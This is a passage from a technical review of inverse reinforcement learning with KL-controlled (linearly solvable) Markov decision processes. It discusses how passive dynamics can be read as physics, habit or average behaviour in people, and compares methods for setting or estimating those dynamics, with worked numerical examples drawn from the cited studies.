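Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the model of the demonstrator to avoid this problem. They observed that an agent in an uncertain world does not learn the next state until after it has acted, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. Their method picks the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrations on chosen statistics, but it counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knew at the time. The recursion that results is

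```
Q(x,a) = q(x) + sum over y of P(y|x,a) v(y)
v(x)   = −log( sum over a of exp(−Q(x,a)) )
π(a|x) = exp( v(x) − Q(x,a) )
```

The agent still randomises over its own actions, but it takes an ordinary expectation over the environment's randomness. Levine reaches the same recursion by starting from the model in which the agent freely chooses the next-state distribution, then forbidding it to alter the transition probabilities. Later work usually adopts this restriction. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) does so, and notes that the resulting model is equivalent to dynamic discrete choice in econometrics.

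An observer who applies this model to the gamble makes no false inference about risk, but learns less about the cost of each outcome. From how often the person presses each button, the observer can infer that A is worse than B by 2.5 on average. Costs of 0 for winning and 5 for losing fit this difference, but so do costs of 4.5 for each. The LMDP gave a unique answer only because it treated the split between winning and losing as the person's choice. To separate the two costs, the observer has to add an assumption, such as cost being proportional to money lost, or watch the person choose among gambles with different odds.

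The observer must also know what each action does, and usually has to assume that the demonstrator knows it too. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) identifies this assumption in earlier work on causal entropy and relaxes it by estimating a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards. In the gamble, the optimist believes the chance of winning is 55%. An observer who assumed that the optimist knew the true odds would infer a cost of 2.5 for losing instead of 5.

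### Converting an ordinary problem into an LMDP

Dvijotham and Todorov anticipated the objection that their method solves a different problem from the one researchers care about. They reply that their formulation is newer but no less natural, since ordinary MDPs often represent a physical world that has continuous actions and its own passive dynamics. This is a good answer for continuous movement, as the example of the hand shows. They also reply that an ordinary problem can be embedded in an LMDP, using Todorov's method of building action costs into the passive dynamics.

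The version for inference assumes that the cost of each step is the sum of an unknown state cost l(x) and a known action cost r(a), and that the observer knows P(y|x,a). The equations for p and the LMDP state cost q are then

```
l(x) + r(a) = q(x) + KL( P(·|x,a) || p(·|x) )     for every action a
```

Take the earlier example of a person who can push left or right, where each push succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to the other side. Let pushing left have a cost of 0 and pushing right a cost of 1. Subtracting one equation from the other removes l and q and leaves

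```
1 = 0.8 log( p(left) / p(right) )
```

The passive odds are therefore exp(1.25), or 3.49 to 1. This gives the same passive probabilities as before, 0.78 and 0.22, because they depend only on the difference between the two action costs. Substituting these probabilities into either equation gives l − q = 0.05. The observer can now invert the LMDP and add 0.05 to the inferred state cost to estimate l.

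The embedding matches the costs of the original actions, but the LMDP agent may still choose any other distribution. Suppose that l is zero and that the cost-to-go is 10 in the state on the right and 0 in the state on the left. An ordinary agent does best by pushing left, with a 10% chance of slipping and an expected cost of 1. The embedded agent slips about once in 77,000 steps, and its cost-to-go is 0.20. Todorov expected the converted problem to have a lower cost-to-go because it has a larger set of controls. In his 2006 test on a grid world with random action costs between 1 and 10, the converted problem's cost-to-go was lower, but it had an R² of 0.986 with the original across states. That is an excellent match for computing a policy, but no single slip in that grid world was disastrous.

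Todorov's embedding method does not fix the problem with the gamble. It requires all the actions in a state to have the same possible next states, and buttons A and B have none in common. Todorov suggests replacing the zero transition probabilities with small positive ones. As these shrink, the equations still have many solutions, because there are three outcomes and only two buttons. One solution is the original passive dynamics, under which the agent ends on A's branch 44% of the time, as before. Another, the least-squares solution that Todorov gives as an example, raises the passive probability of winning on A from 0.05 to 0.36, and the agent then ends on A's branch 88% of the time.

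Dvijotham and Todorov avoid this ambiguity by assuming that each state has as many actions as possible next states. They say that the quality of the solution is not guaranteed, and they rely on experiments to support the assumption. In the main experiment, a grid world, the recovered policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on the small grid and 0.3% above it on the large one. Two older methods recovered the optimal policy exactly from the same data but did not recover the costs.

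The test's design favoured the assumption of free choice. Each action aimed at one neighbouring square and reached it with probability 0.9, with the rest split equally among the other neighbours. Unlike with buttons A and B, no action was riskier than another. The cost depended only on the state, so the embedding gave uniform passive dynamics. The demonstrator also discounted costs by half for each step of delay, so a slip mattered little beyond the next few steps. The results support the LMDP as an approximation where chance adds a little uniform error to every action, but the test did not include a choice between a safe action and a risky one.

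### KL control without free choice

Two later methods keep a KL cost but do not require the agent to control random outcomes. In Ito and Kashima's version, the state and the agent's command fully determine the next state. They define the passive dynamics as what would happen if the commands were random noise, rather than zero. The agent can then produce any distribution over the reachable next states by randomising its commands, and the optimality equation is linear again.

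For this to work in continuous spaces, the agent must be able to issue any command that the noise could have produced, there must be as many command variables as state variables, and each next state must correspond to exactly one command. The last two conditions are unnecessary if the set of commands is discrete. Ito and Kashima used this to simulate balancing a pole on a cart, a system with four state variables but only one force. They restricted the force to 21 values between −20 and 20 newtons, and the resulting policy kept the pole near upright.

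This approach cannot represent chance outside the agent. It does not fit the gamble, because nothing the person does determines whether button A wins. It also changes what counts as effort. In continuous spaces, any fixed command has an infinite KL divergence from a random one, so holding the command at exactly zero would have an infinite control cost, while issuing random commands by default would have none. This is an odd way to model rest, though it might describe a person whose variability comes entirely from their own commands.

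Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, keep chance outside the agent. The agent chooses only a distribution over its commands u. It pays a KL cost for making the whole sequence of states and commands differ from a reference sequence, in which both the commands and the response to them may differ from the real ones. Write ρ(u|x) for the reference policy and R(y|x,u) for the reference response. The optimal policy is proportional to

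```
ρ(u|x) · exp( −KL( P(·|x,u) || R(·|x,u) ) − sum over y of P(y|x,u) v(y) )
```

The cost-to-go enters the formula as an ordinary average. In the gamble, the formula gives the same 8% as for the agent that chooses buttons, provided the reference odds on the buttons are even and the reference response equals the real one. The optimality equation is no longer linear in the desirability, but maximum-likelihood inference is still a convex problem, and the observer does not have to solve the forward problem for each guess.

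Garrabe and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using about 300 pairs of states and commands. Over ten runs it took 40 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes for a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and 25 minutes for a causal entropy method. The KL divergence between the normalised true and inferred costs was 0.0016 for their method, 0.124 for maximum entropy and 0.0047 for causal entropy. The comparison favoured their method because the demonstrations came from their own forward algorithm, which looked only one step ahead. They also inferred navigation costs from the recorded paths of small wheeled robots, and a robot that used the inferred costs reached its destination from new starting points.

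The LMDP fit needs only the passive dynamics and transitions between states. Garrabe and colleagues' method also needs the commands, a model of how the system responds to each command, a reference response, a reference policy, and a cost-to-go that is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Robots log their commands, but a video of a person reaching for a cup doesn't show the commands that moved the hand.

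## What passive dynamics can stand for in a person

A person has no equivalent of a pendulum's motion with the motors off, so researchers have used three different defaults as the passive dynamics: the motion of a body whose muscles exert no force, the behaviour a person falls into without deliberating, and the person's average behaviour across situations. The LMDP's equations are the same for all three, but the meaning of effort and the inferred costs depends on which default is used.

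### A body without muscular effort

The physical reading treats the human body like the pendulum. Falling, swinging and coasting incur no control cost, and effort is the muscular force that alters them. Walking fits this reading because the leg swings forward partly under its own weight, and engineers have built legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without a motor. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw give the example of a rocket, which burns fuel only to deviate from the path it would follow under gravity. The inferred state costs then describe how much muscular control a person would exert to be in one place or posture rather than another, in units that depend on motor noise.

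A physical default does not depend on the person's aims, so an experimenter can measure it without knowing the costs. But under this default, all muscle activity counts as effort, including reflexes and the small corrections that keep a standing person upright, even though few people would describe standing in a queue as an effort to stay upright.

The physical default is also of little use when a choice is not mainly about movement. Suppose someone can press either of two buttons that are equally far away. A hand with slack muscles would press neither, so both presses have the same tiny passive probability. That probability cancels when the observer compares how often the person presses each button, so the result is the same as with uniform passive dynamics. If the person presses the left button nine times in ten out of long habit, the observer will infer that its cost is 2.2 nats lower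 than the right button's.

Researchers can also model physical effort without a KL cost. *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control* (Rigoux and Guigon, 2012) weighs expected rewards directly against the motor effort a person can foresee.

### Habit as the default

Someone who cycles up the same hill to work every morning uses plenty of muscular force. If p describes what they do without deliberating, the ride has no control cost, but taking the bus one day does. Under this reading, p is a default policy and effort means overriding it. The inferred state costs describe what the person is pursuing once the observer has divided the habits out of their behaviour.

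Piray and Daw arrived at this reading through a theory of planning. Planning is hard because the best choice now depends on later choices. In a maze, for example, whether to turn left depends on which way one will turn at the next junction. One shortcut is to store a table, called the successor representation, of how often each place has led to each of the others, and multiply it by the current costs. But the table reflects old choices, so an agent that relies on it can choose badly when a new goal calls for different turns later.

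Piray and Daw propose that the brain stores a table for the default policy instead. If a task has terminal states, the LMDP's linear equation rearranges to

```
z_N = M P exp(−q_T)
M   = ( diag(exp(q_N)) − T )⁻¹
```

Here z_N lists the desirabilities of the non-terminal states and q_N lists their costs. q_T lists the costs of the terminal states, which represent the possible goals. T contains the default probabilities of moving between non-terminal states, and P contains the default probabilities of moving from a non-terminal state to a goal. The table M, which Piray and Daw call the default representation, depends on the default policy and the costs of the non-terminal states, but not on the goals. When the goals change, the agent can keep M and find the new optimal policy with one multiplication.

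In simulations on a decision tree with seven levels and random costs, an agent with a uniform default came close to the lowest possible average cost. The theory also reproduces the result of a classic experiment in which rats explored a maze with two rewarding end boxes and then received shocks in one of them. On the next trial they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shocks. The model produces this avoidance after a change to one entry of q_T.

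A non-uniform default policy can represent habits. Piray and Daw let the default shift slightly towards each choice the agent makes. They trained a simulated agent for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in one of four rooms and then moved the goal. If the new goal was in the same room, the agent performed better with the trained default than with a uniform one. If it was in a different room, the agent tended to enter the old room anyway and performed worse, much as a driver going to the shops might turn towards the office out of habit.

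The same mechanism could explain cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. Most people have far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Suppose the default probability of reading the word is 0.9. Naming the ink every time then has a control cost of 2.3 nats, compared with 0.1 nats for reading the word every time. The optimal agent names the ink correctly 86% of the time if a wrong answer has a cost of 4 nats, and 98% of the time if the cost is 6 nats. Piray and Daw compare their simulation with data from 20 people, who also made fewer errors when they could earn money for correct answers.

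The model also applies to rats that first learn that a signal predicts a certain food, and then that pressing a lever produces the same food. When the signal appears later, they favour that lever, although the signal doesn't change what the lever does. They do this even when they are full. In the model, the signal shifts the default policy towards the food and the actions that lead to it. An agent with nothing to gain follows its default policy, so the rats should still favour the lever when they no longer want the food.

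These successes support different claims. The planning simulations mostly used a uniform default, which contains no habits. The simulations of biases used a skewed default, and Piray and Daw acknowledge that these biases require only the control cost, not planning with M. A stricter test of the combined theory would use chance outcomes. Like the LMDP agent with the two buttons in the previous section, their agent overvalues a state that leads to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The theory therefore predicts that people will make this mistake or take longer to plan to avoid it. In 2021 Piray and Daw knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

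They also treat the KL cost mainly as an approximation that makes planning easier, rather than a resource the person uses up. As its weight λ approaches zero, the bias towards the default disappears and the agent solves the original problem. On this view, the inferred state costs are those of the task itself, and the control cost measures how far the person's method of planning pulls them from the best solution.

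### Average behaviour as the default

If people have limited capacity to process information, there is a reason to prefer one default over all others. Suppose a person meets situation s with probability ρ(s) and chooses action a there with probability π(a|s), while a single default p(a) has to serve for every situation. Write π̄(a) for the person's average behaviour, the sum over s of ρ(s)π(a|s). Because log(π/p) equals log(π/π̄) plus log(π̄/p), the expected control cost splits into two parts:

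```
sum over s of ρ(s) KL(π(·|s) || p)
    = sum over s of ρ(s) KL(π(·|s) || π̄)  +  KL(π̄ || p)
```

The default appears only in the last term, which is zero when p equals π̄, so the best default is the person's average behaviour. The remaining cost is the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the person's actions reveal about the situation. It is zero for someone who behaves the same way in every situation. Under this reading, effort means tailoring each action to its situation, and the inferred costs describe how much that tailoring matters.

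In a task with many steps, the default can depend on where the person is but not on what they are trying to do that day. The same derivation then applies at each location. At a road junction, p(y|x) is the probability that the person takes each turn, averaged over all their errands that pass through it.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive this default for an economic decision maker who does not know what the options are worth and pays λ for each unit of information. The decision maker may ask any questions about the options. Matějka and McKay justify measuring information in this way by noting that the cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions. If c(a,s) is the cost of action a in situation s, the optimal choice probabilities are

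```
π(a|s) = π̄(a) exp(−c(a,s)/λ) / sum over b of π̄(b) exp(−c(b,s)/λ)
```

This is the LMDP's optimal policy with average behaviour as the passive dynamics. It depends on measuring information by Shannon entropy, as the KL divergence does. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *DISCRETE CHOICE AND RATIONAL INATTENTION* that other measures lead to other choice models.

Unlike the pendulum's passive dynamics, π̄ is part of the solution. For example, a person might open doors all day, some of which open with a push and the rest with a pull. With λ set to 1, the right movement has zero cost and the wrong one has a cost of log 3 (1.1 nats). The optimal behaviour depends on the mix of doors.

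| Share of doors that open by pushing | Default probability of pushing | Probability of pushing a push door | Probability of pushing a pull door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 5/6 | 15/16 | 5/8 |
| 3/4 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two thirds of the doors open by pushing, the person pushes most of the pull doors too, although the cost of a mistake has not changed. When three quarters open by pushing, looking at the door is no longer worthwhile. The default probability of pulling is then zero only because the person has stopped considering it, whereas in the physical reading a probability of zero would mean that the person could not pull a door.

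Psychologists study the same trade-off under the name policy compression. In this theory, the person can see the situation but has limited capacity to use it to guide their actions. The 2025 paper *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extends the theory to choices among many actions and links it to the Hick–Hyman law, the finding that people take longer to respond when they have more options.

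### Tests that separate the readings

The defaults lead to different predictions about haste. Take the person who is used to a building where two thirds of the doors open by pushing, and who pushes 63% of the pull doors. Suppose that hurrying doubles λ, the penalty on processing information. If the default is a fixed habit of pushing with probability 5/6, the person will now push 74% of the pull doors. If the default is an average that adjusts optimally, the person will push all of them. A physical default will not change, because a body with slack muscles moves the same way whatever the deadline.

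A change in the mix of doors also separates them. Suppose the person moves from a building where half the doors open by pushing to one where two thirds do. With an unchanged habit, they will still push 25% of the pull doors, but with a fully adjusted average they will push 63%. A physical default should again stay the same, because the new doors don't affect the person's arm.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, ran both kinds of test with 200 people online. Participants saw one of three pictures at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press. In one task, a single picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When participants made mistakes on the two rarer pictures, they more often pressed the common picture's correct key, although the other wrong key was equally likely to earn a reward.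 The effects were small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations) and did not appear when all the pictures were equally frequent.

In a second task, two of the three pictures each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of these keys worked for all three pictures. On each picture with two correct keys, participants preferred the shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations. Neither a standard reinforcement learning model nor one with an added working memory predicts this preference, because both treat equally good keys for the same picture as interchangeable.

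To test the effect of haste, Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one. One key was correct for two of the three pictures. Under time pressure, participants pressed that key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong (an effect of 0.32 standard deviations), while the comparable errors on the other two pictures did not change significantly. This is better evidence for a default than a general rise in errors would be, because the additional mistakes favoured the most common action.

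A limited capacity should also produce more bias towards frequent actions when there are more pictures to remember. Lai and Gershman checked this with earlier data from 40 people. The bias appeared at every number of pictures, but it grew only slightly as the number increased, and possibly not steadily. They had to pool different task designs, which may have obscured the pattern.

Movement experiments can apply the same tests while keeping the body's physics constant. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, had ten people move a robot handle to one of four partly overlapping targets. Every movement had to last 300 milliseconds, and people had either 300 milliseconds to start moving or a shorter limit set for each person. With the shorter limit, movements ended further from their targets on average, and the mutual information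 between target and endpoint fell from 1.08 to 0.98 nats. Peak speed was also about 4% higher, but the extra scatter remained when the researchers compared movements of matching speed. They attribute the scatter to planning, since the arm and the handle were the same in both conditions.

This shows that a purely physical account of p is incomplete, but it is weaker evidence for a pull towards the default, because random noise in planning would also scatter the endpoints, and any scatter lowers the mutual information.

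Schach and colleagues also varied how often each target appeared. When one of the outer targets was more likely than the others, the mutual information fell to 0.76 nats with the longer limit and 0.70 with the shorter one, while people hit the targets as often as before. Endpoints scattered less around frequent targets than around rare ones, which unchanged behaviour could not explain. The fall in mutual information is weaker evidence of adaptation, since a more predictable target leaves less information to process even if people do not adapt. People were somewhat less efficient than when the targets were equally likely, possibly because they had not fully adapted to the new mix.

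Neither study observes the default directly. In principle, a person with no time to think should follow it, but Schach and colleagues point out that people may fail to respond at all. Participants already had to repeat 18% of trials, averaged over all blocks, because they started too late. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* notes that nobody yet understands how the brain implements policy compression, so brain recordings cannot identify the default either.

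Response time offers another kind of test. Lai and Gershman assume that people respond more slowly when log(π/π̄) is larger for the action they choose. This quantity is the control cost of an outcome for Todorov's agent, with average behaviour as the passive dynamics. If the assumption is right, an observer can use response times as well as choices to measure control cost. In a purely physical model, the time taken to choose between two equally distant keys should not depend on how often the person has pressed them for other pictures.

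Distinguishing a habit from an average is harder. Piray and Daw's rule for learning a habit moves the default towards each choice the agent makes, so after long practice in a stable environment the default settles near the agent's average behaviour. The two differ mainly in how they respond to new information. If a person is told that most doors in a new building open by pushing, a default computed from that knowledge can change before they touch a door, while a habit can change only with practice. Schach and colleagues told participants the target probabilities before each block, but each block then gave them 500 trials of practice, so the averaged results do not distinguish the two. Lai and Gershman's participants had to learn by pressing keys, and the comparison models did not include a simple tendency to repeat frequent actions.

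A habit can also have more structure than an average. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* observes that habits tend to depend more on the situation, reward and intention than does perseveration, the repetition of past responses whether or not they still help. It also notes that some agents alternate between responses instead of repeating them. If someone strictly alternates between left and right, a default based on their average of one half each would miss the pattern, while a default that depends on the previous action would capture it completely.

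The averaging period also matters. People have read words throughout their lives, but Lai and Gershman's participants acquired a bias within blocks of about 90 to 150 trials. Some defaults may be even shorter-lived. In the task in *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning*, people saw a set of possible targets before a second signal revealed the right one, so any default they prepared from the first signal would be useful only for that trial.

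### Whether a habit is a preference

Suppose an observer watches the person in the building where two thirds of the doors open by pushing, and sees them push five of every eight pull doors, which is odds of 5 to 3. If the observer assumes a uniform default, they infer that pushing a pull door costs this person 0.5 nats less than pulling it. If they assume a default of pushing with probability 5/6, they infer that pushing costs 1.1 nats more. The observer would therefore interpret the same behaviour as a preference for pushing under the first default and as a mistake under the second.

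The two conclusions differ by log 5, or 1.6 nats, which is the strength of the habit. Matějka and McKay show that an action's default probability is equivalent to adding λ times the logarithm of that probability to the action's payoff. An observer can therefore put the habit in either the passive dynamics or the costs and predict the same choices. Putting it in the costs of an LMDP would require states that record the action, because the state cost q would otherwise be the same for pushing a door and pulling it.

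Putting a habit in p treats it as separate from what the person wants. Stroop errors fit this description, since people who read the word when they have to name the ink do not prefer to get it wrong. Rats that keep favouring a lever for food when they are already full also don't seem to want that food. *The rat's not for turning*, a review of cognitive inflexibility, notes that researchers have long recognised excessive perseverance as part of mental illness. An observer who counted every compulsion as a preference would conclude that someone who washed their hands until they bled was getting what they wanted.

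But habits often exist because they serve a person's aims. The same review describes habitual responding as a way to act quickly and free up mental resources, and Piray and Daw suggest that a default policy can steer people towards behaviour that has worked reliably in the past. An observer who leaves such a habit out of the inferred costs may leave out the aim too. For example, a near-vegetarian might order meat once in a hundred meals, whatever the restaurant. If the observer uses this person's average behaviour as the default, their choices match it exactly and they appear to have no preference. With a uniform default, the observer would infer a preference of 4.6 nats for meals without meat. If the person never ordered meat, the average default could not determine a cost for it, because the ratio of the person's probability of ordering meat to the default probability would be zero over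 zero.

This problem is built into rational inattention. Matějka and McKay prove that a decision maker never chooses an option that is worse than some other option in every situation. The model can therefore measure preferences that vary between situations, but not the strength of a completely stable one. Many people would call their most stable preferences their values.

Some habits are useful without being goals. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) fitted a model with a tendency to repeat past choices to mice that were seeking rewards. In simulations that varied only the strength of this tendency, the mice's own level earned close to the most reward. But a simulated mouse that gave more weight to reward and updated its estimates more slowly earned even more, and repeating past choices did not help it further. The habit helped the real mice because they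 learned poorly from reward. An observer who put the habit in the costs would infer that the mice like repetition, while one who put it in p might assume that they would be better off without it.

Researchers can test such cases by making the outcome of a habit worthless and seeing whether the habit continues, as with the sated rats. Weis and Kunde (2023), in *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, use a related argument about people who stick to one way of solving a problem. People who favor a strategy because it works better should stop favoring it when another works equally well. If they continue, the reason may be a mental constraint, such as the effort of deciding between strategies. But they may also like the familiar strategy for its own sake, as some people do.

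No choice of p is neutral on this question. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses uniform passive dynamics, so it counts every habit as a preference. Using a person's everyday behaviour as p instead removes whatever they routinely do from the inferred costs. A third option is to include in p only habits that persist when they no longer achieve anything. The rats' lever presses would then belong in p. The near-vegetarian's orders would belong in the costs, provided the person would start ordering meat if their reasons for avoiding it disappeared.

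## Ways of setting or estimating the passive dynamics

Inference requires a passive probability for every transition the demonstrator might make, however the researcher interprets the default. Some researchers assume these probabilities or compute them from physics. Others estimate them from baseline data (recordings other than the demonstrations), solve for them from measured costs, or fit part of them to the demonstrations.

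### Uniform probabilities

The simplest way to set the passive dynamics is to give every reachable next state the same probability. This requires only a list of the possible moves from each state. Burdelis (2013) notes in *Temporal Difference Approach in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* that researchers often make this assumption.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes this choice without mentioning passive dynamics. It looks for the most random distribution over whole trajectories that still reproduces how often the demonstrator visited each state. Under that distribution, the probability of a trajectory from x₀ to x_T is

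```
P(x₁, ..., x_T | x₀)  ∝  exp( − sum over t of q(x_t) )
```

To find the same probability in an LMDP, multiply the optimal probabilities of the steps. Since G[z](x) equals exp(q(x))·z(x), a step from x to y has probability p(y|x)·exp(−q(x))·z(y)/z(x). The intermediate desirabilities cancel in the product, which leaves

```
P(x₁, ..., x_T | x₀)  =  p(x₁|x₀) ··· p(x_T|x_{T−1}) · exp( − sum over t of q(x_t) ) / z(x₀)
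```

In the corridor, for example, a drifting walker in cell 1 takes the direct route to the exit with probability 1/8. Multiplying this by the state-cost factor, also 1/8, and dividing by z(1) = 1/41 gives the optimal walker's probability of taking the same route, 41/64.

Dvijotham and Todorov recognised maximum entropy as a special case because the two formulas have the same form when p is uniform. In their grid-world test, the maximum entropy algorithm gave the same result as theirs but took about 20 times as long.

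Maximum entropy and an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics predict the same behaviour, but their inferred costs agree exactly only after a correction for the number of moves each state allows. If k(x) next states are reachable from x, a uniform p contributes a factor of 1/k(x) to each step from x. The maximum entropy formula has no such factor, so its state cost must be q(x) + log k(x). In the corridor, where every cell offers two moves, the maximum entropy cost is 1.39 per step instead of 0.69. This difference is harmless if k is the same everywhere. But if a building has corridor squares with two moves and hall squares with eight, maximum entropy makes the cost of a hall square, relative to a corridor square, 1.39 nats higher than the LMDP does.

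Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning has a uniform default over actions. The entropy of a distribution over k actions is log k minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so a bonus for entropy is equivalent to a penalty for departing from uniform choice. Gleave and Toyer called this method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning in 2022, and anyone who uses it adopts the uniform default, whether or not they think of it as a claim about the demonstrator.

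Dvijotham and Todorov object that uniform passive dynamics are a particular problem for physical systems, which often move in useful ways without control. For example, a pendulum released from a horizontal position falls on its own. An observer who assumed uniform passive dynamics would treat falling and hanging in mid-air as equally likely without control, and would conclude from the fall that the controller preferred the bottom.

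A uniform default also depends on how the observer divides the world into states. Suppose a driver turns left half the time at a junction with one road to the left and one to the right. An observer who treats each road as a state infers no preference. Another observer, who treats the two lanes of the left-hand road as separate states, gives each of the three next states a passive probability of one third. If the driver uses both lanes equally, this observer infers that each left-hand lane costs 0.69 nats more than the road on the right.

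### A physical model without control

An observer who knows the equations of motion can derive the passive dynamics by setting the control to zero. In the continuous model described earlier, this leaves only the drift and the noise. Dvijotham and Todorov built the passive dynamics of their pendulum this way, with σ set to 1 and steps of 0.1 time units.

Burdelis used a much cruder physical model, a simulated walker on a 10 by 10 grid. The walker continues in its last direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other adjacent squares with equal probability. At a wall, it either bounces off or loses the part of its motion that points into the wall. An LMDP's transition probabilities can depend only on the present state, so Burdelis had to include the previous square in the state to give the walker momentum.

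For a person, the drift is easier to estimate than the noise level σ. Researchers can estimate the drift from physical properties such as the weight of a forearm and the stiffness of its joints. But most of the variability in a person's movements appears only when the muscles are active, so researchers cannot measure σ by observing a relaxed body. They have to estimate it from active movement or assume a value, and the costs they infer depend on that value.

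### Regression on exploratory data

An engineer who does not know a machine's physics can estimate its passive dynamics from data. Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2013) did this for a simulated pole and a real robot in *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning*. They sent varied commands to the machine, recorded the state before and after each one, and used least-squares regression to predict the change in state from functions of the state and the command. Setting the command to zero in the fitted formula gives the mean of the passive dynamics.

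The researchers chose the noise level σ themselves instead of estimating it, reasoning that it can be regarded as a parameter that controls how much the machine explores. But σ also determines the control cost of a given torque. Their pole was 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram, and σ was 4. Holding the pole horizontal against gravity takes a torque of 9.8 newton metres, so the control cost is 9.8²/(2·4²), or 3.0 nats per second. If σ were 2, the control cost of the same torque would be 12 nats per second.

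The pole started hanging down, and the controller had to swing it upright and stop it there. Kinjo and colleagues fitted two models to 1,000 recorded transitions. One was linear, so it could not represent gravity's pull on the pole, which varies with the sine of the pole's angle. The other added 25 bump-shaped functions of the state. Over 50 test runs per controller, the more flexible model gave a cost comparable to that with the true physics. The linear model gave a higher cost, but its controller still got the pole upright.

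The robot, Spring Dog, had two driven rear wheels and a camera on a movable neck, and had to approach a battery pack. The researchers ran it under a fixed random policy, then fitted a linear model and a bilinear one, in which the effect of a command could depend on the state. Neither model predicted well where the battery would appear in the image when the robot turned, but all the controllers brought the robot close to its goal within ten seconds from 1.5 metres away. With the linear model and a quadratic state cost, the LMDP controller performed about as well as the standard exact solution for linear systems. Kinjo and colleagues describe the study as the first attempt to use the LMDP on a real robot.

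These results are encouraging for control, but less so for inferring costs, which the study did not attempt. A robot with a poor model can detect that it has gone off course and correct itself at the next step, about 0.3 seconds later, but an observer inferring costs has no such opportunity. If the regression leaves part of gravity out of p, the observer will mistake the effect of gravity for control and adjust the inferred costs to explain it.

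The regression also needs a record of the commands. Without one, an observer could fit only the average movement during exploration, so the estimated default would include the effects of any systematic commands the person gave.

### Baseline data without a model

Uchibe developed a method that never writes down p at all. It needs two sets of transitions, one from the demonstrator and one from the baseline behaviour that serves as the default. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, starts from a relation that follows directly from the optimal policy,

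```
log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) )  =  v(x) − q(x) − v(y)
```

If the agent discounts future costs, v(y) is multiplied by the discount factor.

A classifier can estimate the left-hand side, log(π/p). Suppose it is given 44 of the demonstrator's recorded departures from cell 3 in the corridor, mixed with 44 by a drifting walker, and must predict which of the two made each step. The demonstrator stepped forward 41 times and the drifting walker 22 times, so the odds that a forward step came from the demonstrator are 41 to 22. The logarithm of these odds is 0.62, the same log ratio as before. For a backward step, the odds are 3 to 22 and their logarithm is −1.99. A good classifier therefore learns log(π/p) if both sets contain the same number of departures from each state. Otherwise, a second classifier can estimate and correct for the difference in how often each state appears in the two sets.

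Uchibe built the right-hand side of the relation into the classifier. One neural network represents the state cost and another represents the cost-to-go. Training adjusts both until their combination separates the two sets as well as possible, and the observer can then read the state costs from the first network. The method needs no model of the environment and does not solve the forward problem for each guess at the costs. Uchibe adds that a ratio of two distributions is often easier to estimate than either distribution alone.

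Three people produced the demonstrations, playing 1.5 million frames of six Atari video games: Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Uchibe first considered a baseline program that chose every action at random, but its games ended too early to cover the situations that the players reached. Instead, the program took a random action from every state in the human recordings and recorded the next state. The human and random data then had the same starting states, so the second classifier was unnecessary. Uchibe acknowledges that this method is not always possible in real applications. It requires returning to each recorded state, and an experimenter cannot, for example, return a person to the middle of a tennis stroke.

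The Atari baseline describes the game under random button presses. It correctly treats the ball's flight in Pong as outside the player's control, but it counts everything the player does with the buttons as control, including reaction times and habits. Uchibe calls the uncontrolled transition probabilities "innate" to the system but also says they are arbitrary in theory. He did not compare the inferred rewards with the games' real scoring because he considers inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed, with no unique answer.

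The tests instead measured how well a computer learned to play with the inferred quantities. The method scored higher than simple imitation of the players' actions, and starting from the inferred cost-to-go made learning from the real scores much faster. This shows that the inferred quantities contain useful information about the games, but not that the three players wanted what the networks inferred or that random button presses were effortless for them. Uchibe and Doya later used a log ratio of this kind in an imitation method that combines inverse inference with forward learning (*Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, 2020).

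Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use whole trajectories from a baseline policy. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence, and their method minimises the divergence between the trajectories under the baseline policy and those under the learned policy. When the learned trajectories must also match the demonstrations on chosen averages, a minimisation of this kind gives each trajectory ς a probability of the form

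```
P(ς)  ∝  b(ς) exp( − total state cost of ς )
```

where b(ς) is its probability under the baseline policy. This is the LMDP's trajectory formula with the baseline in place of the passive dynamics. The observer can estimate the sum that normalises these probabilities by weighting recorded baseline trajectories, without knowing the transition probabilities that produced them.

Uchibe reports that the method samples from a uniform distribution. But random actions in a real environment do not make all next states equally likely, because gravity and momentum also affect the next state. Boularias and colleagues tested the method on simulated car racing, a grid world and a ball-in-a-cup task, and found that it learned good policies from a few demonstrations.

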